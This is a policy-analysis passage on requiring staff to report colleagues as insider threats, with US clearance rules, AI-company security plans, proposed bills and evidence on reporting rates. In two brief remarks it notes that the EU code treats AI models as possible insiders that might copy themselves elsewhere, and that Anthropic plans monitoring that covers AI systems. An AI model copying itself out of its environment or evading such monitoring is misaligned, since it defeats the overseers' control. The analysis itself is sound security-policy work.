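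The next change came after Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, leaked hundreds of thousands of government documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. In October 2011 President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required every agency that used classified computer networks to set up an insider-threat programme. The order also created a task force to write common minimum standards, which Obama issued in November 2012. The standards required each agency to put a senior official in charge, monitor what users did on classified networks, and train new employees within 30 days to recognise and report signs of an insider threat. Agencies also had to give the programme's staff access to security, counterintelligence, personnel and computer records.

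The 2011 order and the 2012 standards mainly gave each agency an office that could check an employee's report about a colleague against other records. They did little to change what individuals had to report.

### Directive 3 and its list

In September 2013, a contractor with a security clearance shot and killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. The government then reviewed how agencies vet their staff, and President Obama approved the review's recommendations in 2014. In a May 2017 leaflet, *Frequently Asked Questions for Departments and Agencies*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, traced its new reporting rules to that review.

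ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), issued in December 2016 and in effect from the following June, turned the 1995 expectation into an order. It applies to almost everyone who has access to classified information or holds a sensitive position, including contractors and consultants. These people "shall alert agency heads or designees" to eight kinds of behaviour by others covered by the directive, if the behaviour "may be of potential security or counterintelligence (CI) concern". The words "may" and "potential" set a very low threshold for reporting.

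| Behaviour to report | Act, or sign of character, health or money |
|---|---|
| Unwillingness to follow rules or cooperate with security requirements | Character, though usually visible through acts |
| Unexplained affluence or excessive debt | Money |
| Alcohol abuse | Health |
| Illegal use or misuse of drugs, or drug activity | Act, sometimes also health |
| Apparent or suspected mental health issues, given reason to believe they may affect the person's ability to protect information | Health |
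| Criminal conduct | Act |
| Any activity that "raises doubts" about whether the person's continued eligibility is clearly consistent with national security | Character, as a catch-all |
| Misuse of government property or information systems | Act |

Only three of the eight entries are acts. Of these, misuse of information systems is the most closely tied to stealing secrets, since criminal conduct, another of the three, covers shoplifting as well as espionage. The other five depend on staff noticing a colleague's character, health or finances. An investigator in 1953 would have recognised most of those five.

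Staff must report their own foreign contacts and approaches from recruiters, but no entry on the list specifically tells them to report a colleague's. An employee who learned that a teammate was secretly meeting a foreign official would have to report it under the entry about unwillingness to follow rules, or under the catch-all entry.

The catch-all makes most of the other entries unnecessary, because anything that worries a colleague could come under it. It also adapts Eisenhower's 1953 test, which required the head of a department to decide, after an investigation, whether someone's employment was clearly consistent with national security. Directive 3 requires colleagues to report any activity that makes them doubt that a person meets this test. A report only begins an inquiry, so it makes sense to require less evidence for reporting than for dismissal. The danger is that colleagues, who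 have no way to investigate, may report a mere impression.

An appendix to the directive specifies what a report must contain. For an arrest, this includes the date, the charges and the outcome, and for a financial problem, the amount and the reason. The appendix doesn't require reporters to say how they know, so a report may not show whether a colleague saw the arrest or heard about it at lunch. That difference affects how much an investigator can rely on the report.

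#### What silence costs

Staff who fail to comply can face administrative action, including loss of eligibility for classified work. As Greene found, a person whose job depends on a clearance may lose the job and be unable to work in much of their profession. The directive sets no criminal penalty for failing to report a colleague, although other laws may apply to someone who helps a spy.

In its leaflet, ODNI let each agency decide how serious something must be before staff have to report it, and how to discipline those who don't. Two people at different agencies who overlook the same colleague's debts might therefore face very different consequences. ODNI also told agencies that they would get no extra money to carry out the directive, so they had to handle more reports with their existing investigators or find the money elsewhere in their budgets.

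### How the rule reaches private companies

Defence contractors are the closest parallel to AI companies among the organisations under Directive 3, because they are private employers with commercial work of their own. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), issued as federal regulation 32 CFR Part 117, made the directive binding on contractor staff who are eligible for access to classified information. DCSA's summary sheet, the *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid*, confirms that the duty to report others applies to people with either secret or top secret clearances.

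The sheet comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which supervises most of these companies. DCSA's letter to contractors, *ISL 2021-02* (2021), required them to comply by 24 August 2021, with extra time for the rules on foreign travel. Each company also had to write down how its employees would report one another. DCSA inspectors began checking compliance in March 2022.

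An employee with a concern tells the company's facility security officer, the manager responsible for protecting classified information. If the concern qualifies as adverse information, the officer enters an incident report in a government database. Adverse information includes anything that reflects badly on a cleared employee's integrity or character, or suggests that they may be less able to protect secrets. If the company learns of actual, probable or possible espionage, it must also write promptly to the FBI. These steps come from *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, and from the agency's letter.

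Under the regulation, "Contractors will not make reports based on rumor or innuendo." This restraint applies to what the company sends to the government. It doesn't expressly limit what an employee should tell the security officer, who therefore has to separate information from gossip. If an engineer tells the officer that a teammate "seems to have a lot of money lately", this could be unexplained affluence, which the employee must report, or a rumour, which the company must not pass on. The regulation provides no test for telling them apart. The officer would have to look for firmer evidence, such as a purchase that the engineer saw or an inheritance that the teammate had already declared.

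Other provisions encourage companies to report. *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 court decision, protects contractors from defamation claims over reports that the government requires. Dismissing an employee doesn't end the company's duty to report them. The government can also withhold a source's identity from the person they reported, if it expressly promised the source confidentiality. A colleague who reports today can therefore have much the same confidentiality as an informant in 1947.

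Contractors must discipline employees who break the rules, and the penalties must increase with the seriousness of the violation. They must also track violations to recognise a pattern of carelessness or a possible insider. The version of the regulation in force on 15 July 2026 contained all these provisions and still relied on Directive 3.

### Official advice on doubtful cases

Staff are generally told to report when they are unsure. USALearning's government training video, *SEAD 3 Reporting Requirements for Industry*, tells contractors to report any activity that raises doubts about a cleared person's ability to protect national security. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, gives its staff a similar instruction and warns that failing to comply could count against them in a security decision. The University of Alabama in Huntsville uses even broader language,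 asking cleared staff to report behaviour that "might in some way impact national security" and a co-worker's ability to do such work well.

The most demanding example is *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power. Clearance holders have five days to report and may be disciplined if they are late. The NRC's list of reportable information about others is much longer than the directive's. It includes criminal charges that a court has dismissed, treatment for a mental illness that may seriously impair judgement, any change in a colleague's association with a foreign-owned interest, and having a parent, sibling, spouse or child who lives in a country whose interests may be adverse to those of the United States.

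That last item concerns where a person's relatives live, not how the person behaves. Applicants for clearances already have to list their close relatives and where they live, so a colleague's report would often give the agency information it had. The rule would also single out people with family in particular countries. At an AI company, where many researchers come from abroad, it would produce many reports about people who had done nothing wrong.

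DCSA's letter to contractors is much more precise about what people must report about themselves than about what they must report about colleagues. It explains, for example, that an employee need not declare foreign property held through a diversified fund, or ordinary dealings with a landlord while living abroad. For colleagues' behaviour, where worked examples are most needed, it gives none and refers readers to the directive's list.

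The rules on mental health have a similar imbalance. Under the letter, contractors' employees report their own condition if it falls into defined categories, such as hospitalisation or certain diagnoses, or if they feel that it substantially harms their judgement. Directive 3 requires colleagues to report "apparent or suspected" problems that they have reason to believe may affect security. An employee who feels depressed but is coping may therefore have nothing to declare, while a worried teammate may have a duty to report them. The NRC encourages staff to seek help and assures them that treatment won't automatically count against a clearance, but someone who has read the rest of its list might still say less at work.

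ClearanceJobs (2021), a recruitment and news site for people with security clearances, called the requirement to report others the "nark rule" and said many clearance holders were confused about what they had to report about themselves. The nickname suggests that some clearance holders saw reporting others as informing on friends, though a single trade site is limited evidence.

### Trained observers at nuclear sites

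US nuclear sites also require staff to report one another, but do more to prepare them. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 73.56, requires operators of commercial nuclear power plants to run a behavioural observation programme covering everyone who may enter the protected parts of the plant without an escort. The operator trains these workers to recognise behaviour that could endanger the plant, and they must report concerns to a supervisor or another designated manager. A reviewing official then reassesses whether the person reported should keep their access. Supervisors also review each worker once a year, so the programme doesn't depend entirely on colleagues reporting one another.

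The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program, under 10 CFR Part 712, is stricter. People who work with nuclear weapons and certain nuclear materials must be certified every year, which involves a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security check. Supervisors watch for signs such as unusual stress, hostility towards colleagues, repeated financial irresponsibility and marked changes in mood. Certified workers must report such signs in one another. A manager can immediately take someone off sensitive work over a safety or security concern. The regulation treats this as a precaution rather than a finding against the worker, and removal alone is not a reason to cut their pay.

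A supervisor who sees the same people every day has a better idea of what is normal for each than a colleague who meets one of them occasionally. Training may also make reports more consistent. But a supervisor can be the suspect's friend, or the insider, and a programme that depends on daily contact would work poorly for researchers who often work from home.

The signs are also better suited to nuclear safety than to detecting theft. A reactor operator who arrives drunk is dangerous whether or not they are disloyal, so a report of drunkenness identifies the hazard directly. Drinking is only weak evidence that a researcher intends to copy model weights. An AI company could more usefully borrow these programmes' responses, particularly paid, reversible removal from sensitive work, which lets managers act quickly without first deciding that someone is guilty.

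The power-plant rules may change. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules by November 2026.

### Encouragement in the United Kingdom

The UK's National Protective Security Authority, part of the security service MI5, advises businesses and other organisations on threats, including insiders. It cannot order a private company to make staff report one another, but its campaign *It's OK to Say* encourages employees to speak up about unusual or worrying behaviour at work. The authority advises employers to provide a trusted way to report, and to respond proportionately so that staff feel able to use it. UK government staff with security clearances have separate obligations, such as declaring changes in their own circumstances.

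With no penalty for silence, the security team should receive fewer empty reports, but an employee who has seen something serious can also choose not to report it. An employer can partly solve this problem by requiring staff, under its own rules, to report a few specific acts, such as lending someone a badge, and only encouraging them to report anything else. Clinton's 1995 order made a similar distinction. The British approach is also closer than Directive 3 to RAND's recommendations for AI companies.

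## What do AI companies and lawmakers require now?

At AI companies, Directive 3 applies only to staff who have access to classified information or hold sensitive positions. Employers decide what other staff must report about their colleagues. Staff handbooks and employment contracts are usually private, so a company could require staff to report colleagues without announcing it. The leading developers publicly describe mostly monitoring, training and limits on access. Lawmakers have concentrated on requiring companies to report to governments and on protecting employees who expose their employer's failures.

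### Which insiders Anthropic promises to stop

Anthropic has changed its position on insiders more than once in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy's ASL-3 Security Standard was meant for models that could seriously help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It aimed to protect the weights against most attackers, including criminals, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. The standard at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this aim, according to Anthropic's web page about the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic first applied the standard to a model eight days later.

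"Sophisticated" referred to an insider's access, not their skill. The definitions appear in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), a critical post by Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong. A sophisticated insider had permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights, or could request it, while a basic insider had no such access. A skilled hacker in the marketing department therefore counted as basic. Anthropic promised to prevent theft by employees who couldn't reach the weights directly, but made no such promise about those who could. It had controls for the second group, such as two-person approval, but didn't claim that they were sufficient.

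Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strongest language about insiders is in the industry recommendations. They say that once AI can replace a developer's entire research staff, or dramatically speed up AI progress, the developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own.

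Anthropic plans to collect records of all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It calls this an "eyes on everything" state. Plans of this kind are public goals against which the company will grade itself, not firm commitments. If it works, the system could compare far more records than a human team.

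In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding security plans that included teaching employees about insider risk and setting up an insider-threat programme to "incentivize risk reporting". This would encourage staff to report rather than require them to. The plans also included fake model weights, which nobody has a good reason to open, and regular sweeps of offices for hidden surveillance devices. Both can expose an insider without colleagues having to judge anyone's character.

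Anthropic has expanded its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, releasing the new version internally in February 2026 and publicly in March. The policy protects staff from retaliation and lets them make informal inquiries before alleging a violation. It covers whether the company keeps its own promises, but an employee who is unsure about a colleague would benefit from a similar way to inquire informally.

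#### Do a cloud provider's staff count?

Habryka's main complaint was that Claude's weights sit in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where he argued that an executive could order a team to copy them. If so, Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to protect the weights from corporate spies. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think such an attempt worth the risk within a year.

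Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the standard everywhere it deployed its models. His colleague Holden Karnofsky said the scenario was outside the policy's scope, because he read "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access. Habryka thought that under this reading 2,000 to 3,000 people would be sophisticated insiders, when he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, but said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

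A duty to report colleagues would run into the same problem. Anthropic can discipline its own engineers for keeping quiet, but not a data-centre technician who works for Amazon. It would have to persuade Amazon to impose a matching rule, and the two companies would need to agree on who investigates reports.

### What OpenAI teaches its staff

OpenAI's security training warns employees about spies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account that Mint carried in October 2026, after the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan. The training, which predates his arrest, includes a story about a spy who keeps turning up with a child at a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee and asks about their work. It also warns of people who offer money, eavesdrop in cafés or try to seduce employees. It tells staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office, and to wipe whiteboards clean in case a spy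 has recruited someone on the kitchen or cleaning staff. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

Most of this teaches employees to recognise an approach from an outsider and to be careful themselves. Someone who has heard the playground story may be quicker to report a similar encounter to the security team. The story helps less with a teammate who seems short of money or asks too many questions. Mint's account mentions no rule requiring staff to report each other.

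OpenAI has listed "insider-risk programs" among its defences, along with monitoring and controls on access and outgoing data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. The company had earlier dismissed some members of its insider risk team, whose job includes keeping the weights from leaving the company. Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, attributed this to The Information, a technology news site, and wrote that OpenAI had confirmed the changes. Dismissals could leave such a team with fewer people to read reports from colleagues.

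After Alfozan's arrest, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some of these staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in protecting against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. One of Reuters' sources said a senior executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August, two months before the arrest.

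The most specific complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

Such broad access makes colleagues less useful as observers. If every engineer can read about every project, an engineer who studies another team's design is doing nothing unusual, and teammates have no obvious reason to mention it. Once the company restricts a project, trying to get round the restriction is a specific act that even a narrow reporting duty could cover.

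OpenAI's next announcement was mainly about software flaws, which matter less to an insider who already has access. On 3 November it said it would run another internal "security sprint" with Cathedral Systems, a start-up that had recently claimed to have hacked Anthropic. It also raised its rewards for finding vulnerabilities to as much as $172,000, according to the post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026).

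### Google DeepMind and the level companies have reached

Google DeepMind ties its security recommendations to RAND's security levels (SLs). The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended controls roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommended SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Because RAND's threat model includes insiders only from SL3 upwards, a company that followed these recommendations to the letter could release a model with dangerous biological knowledge before it had a full insider-threat programme.

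Google's public code of conduct is broader and vaguer. It has long ended by telling staff to speak up if they see something they think isn't right. This is closer to the British campaign than to Directive 3, because the code encourages staff to use their judgement and doesn't list warning signs to look for in colleagues.

Outside estimates of companies' actual security are scarce and rough. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story and published in April 2025, puts its fictional leading company at SL2 in early 2026. The company is a composite, so this is an informed guess about the industry rather than an inspection of any one developer. Habryka's criticism of Anthropic in November 2025 relied on public information about where the company hosts its models, and he could not check the protections there.

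Evidence about particular weaknesses is firmer. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. Reuters reported the break-in, and OpenAI said it had since taken steps to prevent similar attacks. A single successful attack can't establish a RAND level, which depends on dozens of separate controls, and this one doesn't show that anyone could have reached the weights.

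### What S. 5601 would require

The proposal in the US Congress closest to this subject is S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not yet law.

According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a company would have to meet two conditions to come under the bill:

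- it has, or is seeking, Defense Department contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them;
- it spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, or it uses a model from a company that did.

The bill would therefore cover the largest developers, as well as firms that build military products on those developers' models, but not a developer that avoided large defence contracts, however valuable its weights were.

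The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to write the detailed regulations. These would require each company to disclose its policies on vetting staff, reducing insider threats, controlling access, securing its supply chain and preventing anyone from stealing or tampering with models and weights. The company would also have to report known or suspected incidents that materially affect the security of its models, including espionage, theft and sabotage. It would have to submit all this with any bid and recertify it at least every 90 days.

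The company would have a shorter deadline, 72 hours, to notify the department of anything that presents an acute national security risk. The secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees of both chambers.

All the obligations that The Vanguard USA describes fall on the company or the secretary, so an engineer who did not report a suspicious colleague would face no penalty under them. The bill also calls for guidance on reducing insider threats, but companies would not have to follow it.

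It could still encourage companies to impose duties of their own. A company can only report what it knows about, so one that has promised to disclose suspected espionage might well require staff to report any suspicion to it. The word "suspected" could also put companies under pressure to pass on weak allegations. Suppose an employee says, without other evidence, that a teammate is passing secrets to a foreign government. If that counts as a suspected incident of acute risk, the company has three days to decide whether to give the Pentagon an allegation it has barely begun to check. The regulations would need to specify how much evidence is required before a colleague's suspicion counts as an incident.

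#### Related proposals in Congress

S. 5601's 72-hour notice grew out of a bill that Senator Gillibrand introduced in June. According to a summary from her office, the reporting period in that bill starts when the company discovers the incident. Such a rule speeds up notification but not detection. In the xAI case, the period would have started only after the 17 days the company took to notice the alleged copying. The text of the June bill on GovInfo covers attempts to get at models through "insider threats, compromised personnel, covert affiliations, or other deceptive means". Linwei Ding's hidden role at a Chinese start-up would be a covert affiliation.

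Banks has described an aim that goes well beyond reporting thefts. In an interview summarised in Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, he said that language he had worked on for the annual defence bill would make AI contractors report potential insider threats, which would include people who have not stolen anything. He mentioned Chinese nationals in particular.

On 7 October, Banks also asked the Pentagon to find out from developers what counterintelligence measures they have, which assets they consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he argued that private companies could not handle the threat alone. His letter asked for this information and a briefing but imposed no requirements.

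In the House of Representatives, Jackson (2026) proposed in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that the defence secretary issue voluntary guidance for AI contractors on vetting, access controls, auditing, monitoring and anomaly detection. The amendment explicitly leaves contractors free to adopt none of it. Reports by colleagues are not among the listed topics.

### The European code of practice

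The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders.

The chapter's insider measures include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably gain, access to unreleased weights. Signatories also train staff to recognise and report insider threats. As in RAND's recommendations, the company must provide the training, and the code doesn't require companies to punish employees who fail to report. The code also treats AI models as possible insiders and calls for isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere.

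If somebody steals the weights, a signatory to the code has about five days to first report the theft to the EU's AI Office, compared with 72 hours under S. 5601. The code also asks companies to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year, and not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks from a model. A company that follows the code must therefore both teach its staff to report insiders and protect some of the people who take information outside the company.

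### When a whistleblower looks like an insider

An employee who plans to expose a dangerous practice and one who plans to steal secrets may both collect documents, complain about management and speak to an official or a lawyer. Colleagues usually see the behaviour without knowing its purpose, so a duty to report anyone who seems disaffected or contacts outsiders would cover both employees.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against staff who disclose certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It also bars developers from adopting rules that prevent such disclosures. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

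SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A software engineer who thinks too many people can read the company's code may not meet either condition. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain publicly how they protect unreleased weights from theft by "internal or external parties". But its incident-reporting rules treat a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

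The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further on security. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in early November. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation or a security vulnerability, including a lapse that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology. They would have six years to bring a claim, but the bill offers them no financial reward.

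| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Low-threshold duty to report colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Staff who assess or manage critical risks | Current and former staff; contractors | All staff the rule covers |
| Usual subject | The employer | The employer | A colleague |
| Grounds needed | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | A doubt |
| Choice | May speak | May speak | Must speak |
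| Who faces a penalty | An employer that retaliates | An employer that retaliates | An employee who stays silent |

The two kinds of rule sometimes support each other. An employee who reports a teammate for getting round the controls on model weights may also be disclosing a security vulnerability, in which case the pending bill could protect the employee from retaliation. That protection would be useful because staff may hesitate to report a popular or powerful colleague.

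A duty to report colleagues conflicts with whistleblower protections when the suspicious behaviour is the disclosure itself. Suppose a researcher tells a friend at work that she has spoken to the attorney general's office about a dangerous model. If staff must report even slight suspicions, the friend may have to report the conversation. The company then learns who the whistleblower is, perhaps before she has finished talking to the authorities. If it later investigated her files, she would find it hard to prove whether this was honest security work or retaliation. Even if no manager abused the rule, she would have a good reason to tell nobody at work.

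A company could reduce the conflict by writing the exception into the duty. Employees would not have to report a colleague for contacting a regulator, a lawyer or the board, or for criticising the company. They would still have to report a colleague who copied weights to an unapproved machine, whatever the motive. The exception is much easier to draft for a narrow duty, which lists specific acts, than for a low-threshold one.

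### The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In 2023, Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Three people told Reuters he was worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year, after an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, he shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

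OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had formally warned him for taking the memo to the board. He said OpenAI told him at his dismissal that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. By his account, the leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He said the company considered a line about its planning for such AI by 2027 or 2028 to be confidential.

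OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security.

Both accounts say that he raised concerns about security, but they differ on whether this led to his dismissal. He could have both shared something he shouldn't have and lost favour because of the memo. The later reports that other OpenAI staff had similar worries make his warning look more reasonable, but they don't establish why the company dismissed him.

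Under a low-threshold duty, a colleague might have felt obliged to report Aschenbrenner well before the alleged leak. He thought management was failing at security, had bypassed it to go to the board, and had discussed his work with people outside the company. None of this is evidence that he wanted to help China, and the memo argued for stronger defences against that country. A narrow duty would not have covered the memo, and would have covered the document he sent out only if the company had clearly marked such material as restricted.

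If the pending federal bill had been law in 2023, it might have protected the memo as a disclosure of a security vulnerability. Sending a planning document to outside researchers for comments would be much harder to defend as whistleblowing. An investigator would have to treat the two acts separately, which is difficult if the investigator reports to the managers whose security the memo criticised.

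## Do people report colleagues when the rules require it?

US government staff with security clearances seldom report one another, even when the rules require it. They are more willing to report an open breach of security than a colleague's drinking or depression, but some don't report open breaches either. Agencies have rarely counted the reports they receive, so most of the evidence comes from interviews, surveys and inquiries after a leak.

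### What cleared staff would and would not report

The main studies come from the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research office of the US Defense Department. For *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) interviewed 45 security managers and other officials at 20 federal agencies. They also held focus groups with 20 supervisors and 19 co-workers at two military installations and one intelligence agency. Defence regulations had required supervisors to report since at least 1979 and co-workers since 1987.

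None of the 20 agencies kept data on how often staff used their reporting channels, but the managers agreed that reports were rare. Most came from employees reporting themselves, often just before a routine reinvestigation. Supervisors reported less often, and co-workers hardly at all. More than half of the agencies had a hotline, but staff used it mainly for fraud and waste.

PERSEREC's earlier research on case files supports the managers' impression. In a sample of 4,721 reinvestigations, interviews with co-workers produced relevant information in only 1–3% of the cases that included them, depending on the agency, and interviews with supervisors did so in 2–5%. Many of the people under review had probably done nothing worth reporting, so these numbers don't measure how much colleagues held back. A study of 864 cases in which someone lost a clearance is more informative, because each involved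 a serious problem. Co-workers supplied at most about 1% of the information. Supervisors supplied 13% in the military, but only 4–5% for civilian employees and contractors, whose workplaces are more like an AI company.

Supervisors in the focus groups said they would report security violations, foreign contacts, computer misuse, violence and unexplained wealth. They were much less willing to report drinking, marital trouble or mental illness, which they preferred to handle themselves. One supervisor guessed that for every report about alcohol or mental health, a hundred cases went unreported. A co-worker described a colleague who reeked of alcohol in the lift. Everyone knew, and managers had already disciplined him, but he kept drinking.

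Both groups accepted that the government should ask them to report, though many did not see how a divorce was relevant to espionage. Both also complained that nobody had told them which behaviour they had to report, what the security office did with a report or what would happen to the person they named.

The focus groups were small, and security staff at each site had invited the participants, who may have been more cooperative than their colleagues. Participants were confident that they would report anything serious, but that is easier to say than to do. Wood and Marshall-Mies described the case of Jerry Whitworth, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for the Soviet Union. His colleagues saw him copying from a sensitive communications line without permission, noticed classified papers in his locker and knew that he took such papers home. They assumed he was keeping up with his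 work, and nobody reported him before his arrest. Staff who are willing to report a serious breach may still not recognise one when a friend commits it.

Some spies have said that supervisors or colleagues dismissed clear signs of their depression or stress, while several others said nobody had noticed it. These accounts come from classified interviews for a leaked government report, part of which Harper's published as *Turning a Blind Eye to Spies* (1994). Caught spies may have reasons to blame other people, and the accounts don't show how many honest employees were equally unhappy.

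### Reporting rates among people who saw something

Surveys that ask people what they witnessed and whether they reported it come closer to measuring compliance. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees the federal civil service, ran one in 1992. Wood and Marshall-Mies used its results as a stand-in for missing data on security reports. Of 13,432 federal employees, 18% had personally seen or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. Half of those had reported it, up from 30% in 1983.

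Doctors are also expected to report one another. For *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (2010), DesRoches and colleagues surveyed 1,891 US doctors in seven specialties, about 64% of those they approached. Only 64% of the respondents fully agreed that doctors should always report a colleague who is significantly impaired or incompetent. Seventeen per cent had direct personal knowledge of such a colleague where they worked, and two-thirds of these doctors had reported the colleague to the relevant authority.

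| What the person saw or knew of | Number of people | Share who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a government post for private gain | 281 | 35% |
| Stealing of government property | 140 | 37% |
| Stealing of government money | 47 | 53% |
| Bribes or kickbacks | 23 | 78% |
| An impaired or incompetent doctor | 309 | 67% |

Federal employees were more likely to report more serious acts, although the figure for bribery rests on only 23 people. About a third of the doctors did not report, even though they were judging conduct within their own expertise and the question was about direct knowledge rather than suspicion. The true reporting rates may be lower in both groups, since people describing their own behaviour may exaggerate how often they did the right thing.

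A second witness to a theft of model weights may add less protection than it would if the witnesses acted independently. If each had a two-thirds chance of reporting the theft, two independent witnesses would give an 89% chance of at least one report. Witnesses who know about each other are not independent, because each may leave reporting to the other. Among the doctors with direct knowledge, the most common reason for saying nothing, given by 19%, was that they thought someone else was dealing with the problem. Another 15% thought nothing would come of a report, and 12% feared retribution.

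### A short list of reportable acts

Wood and Marshall-Mies proposed narrowing what staff must report, in order to get more reports of the most serious behaviour. They wanted PERSEREC to write a list of acts that posed a palpable threat to national security, with examples, and to leave out personal problems that people were unlikely to report anyway. Supervisors would refer staff with such problems to counselling or other help.

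The list followed in 2005, when Wood, Crawford and Lang, in *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*, reviewed the government's overlapping rules and compared what they required. PERSEREC called its list Counterintelligence Reporting Essentials, or CORE. It has four headings, with items that include:

- recruitment: contact with someone linked to a foreign intelligence service, or a request for information outside official channels;
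- collecting information: asking others for classified material without authorisation, keeping it at home, or using unauthorised recording devices in secure areas;
- passing information on: removing classified material without permission, or sending it over an insecure channel;
- other suspicious behaviour: repeatedly volunteering for work that widens access, or working outside normal hours without a reason.

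Most of the first three groups would apply well at an AI company. An employee could recognise a colleague copying weights to a personal machine without knowing anything about the colleague's finances or loyalties. The last group would apply less well, because it takes some speculation to decide that an engineer has no good reason to be at work at midnight. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Personnel Security for Industry & Academia* nevertheless describes all the behaviours on the list as requiring "little or no speculation".

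The Center offers CORE as a job aid, but the binding rules stayed long. The Department of Defense's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (2011) listed reportable contacts, activities and behaviours in three tables, which *U.S. DoD Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* reproduces. The tables contain 53 entries on foreign intelligence, terrorism and computer misuse. Directive 3 then added its catch-all about doubts. In July 2025, the U.S. Army's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting* (2025) still spread reportable matters across several tables.

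Under the 2011 directive, staff can face punishment for failing to report behaviour covered by 41 of its 53 entries, including unauthorised copying and attempts to obtain information that a person's job does not require. They must also report unexplained wealth and odd foreign trips, but silence about these cannot on its own justify punishment. An AI company could usefully copy this distinction and penalise silence only about observed acts. It would need to choose those acts more carefully than the directive did, because the directive allows punishment for not reporting a colleague's unwarranted work outside normal hours.

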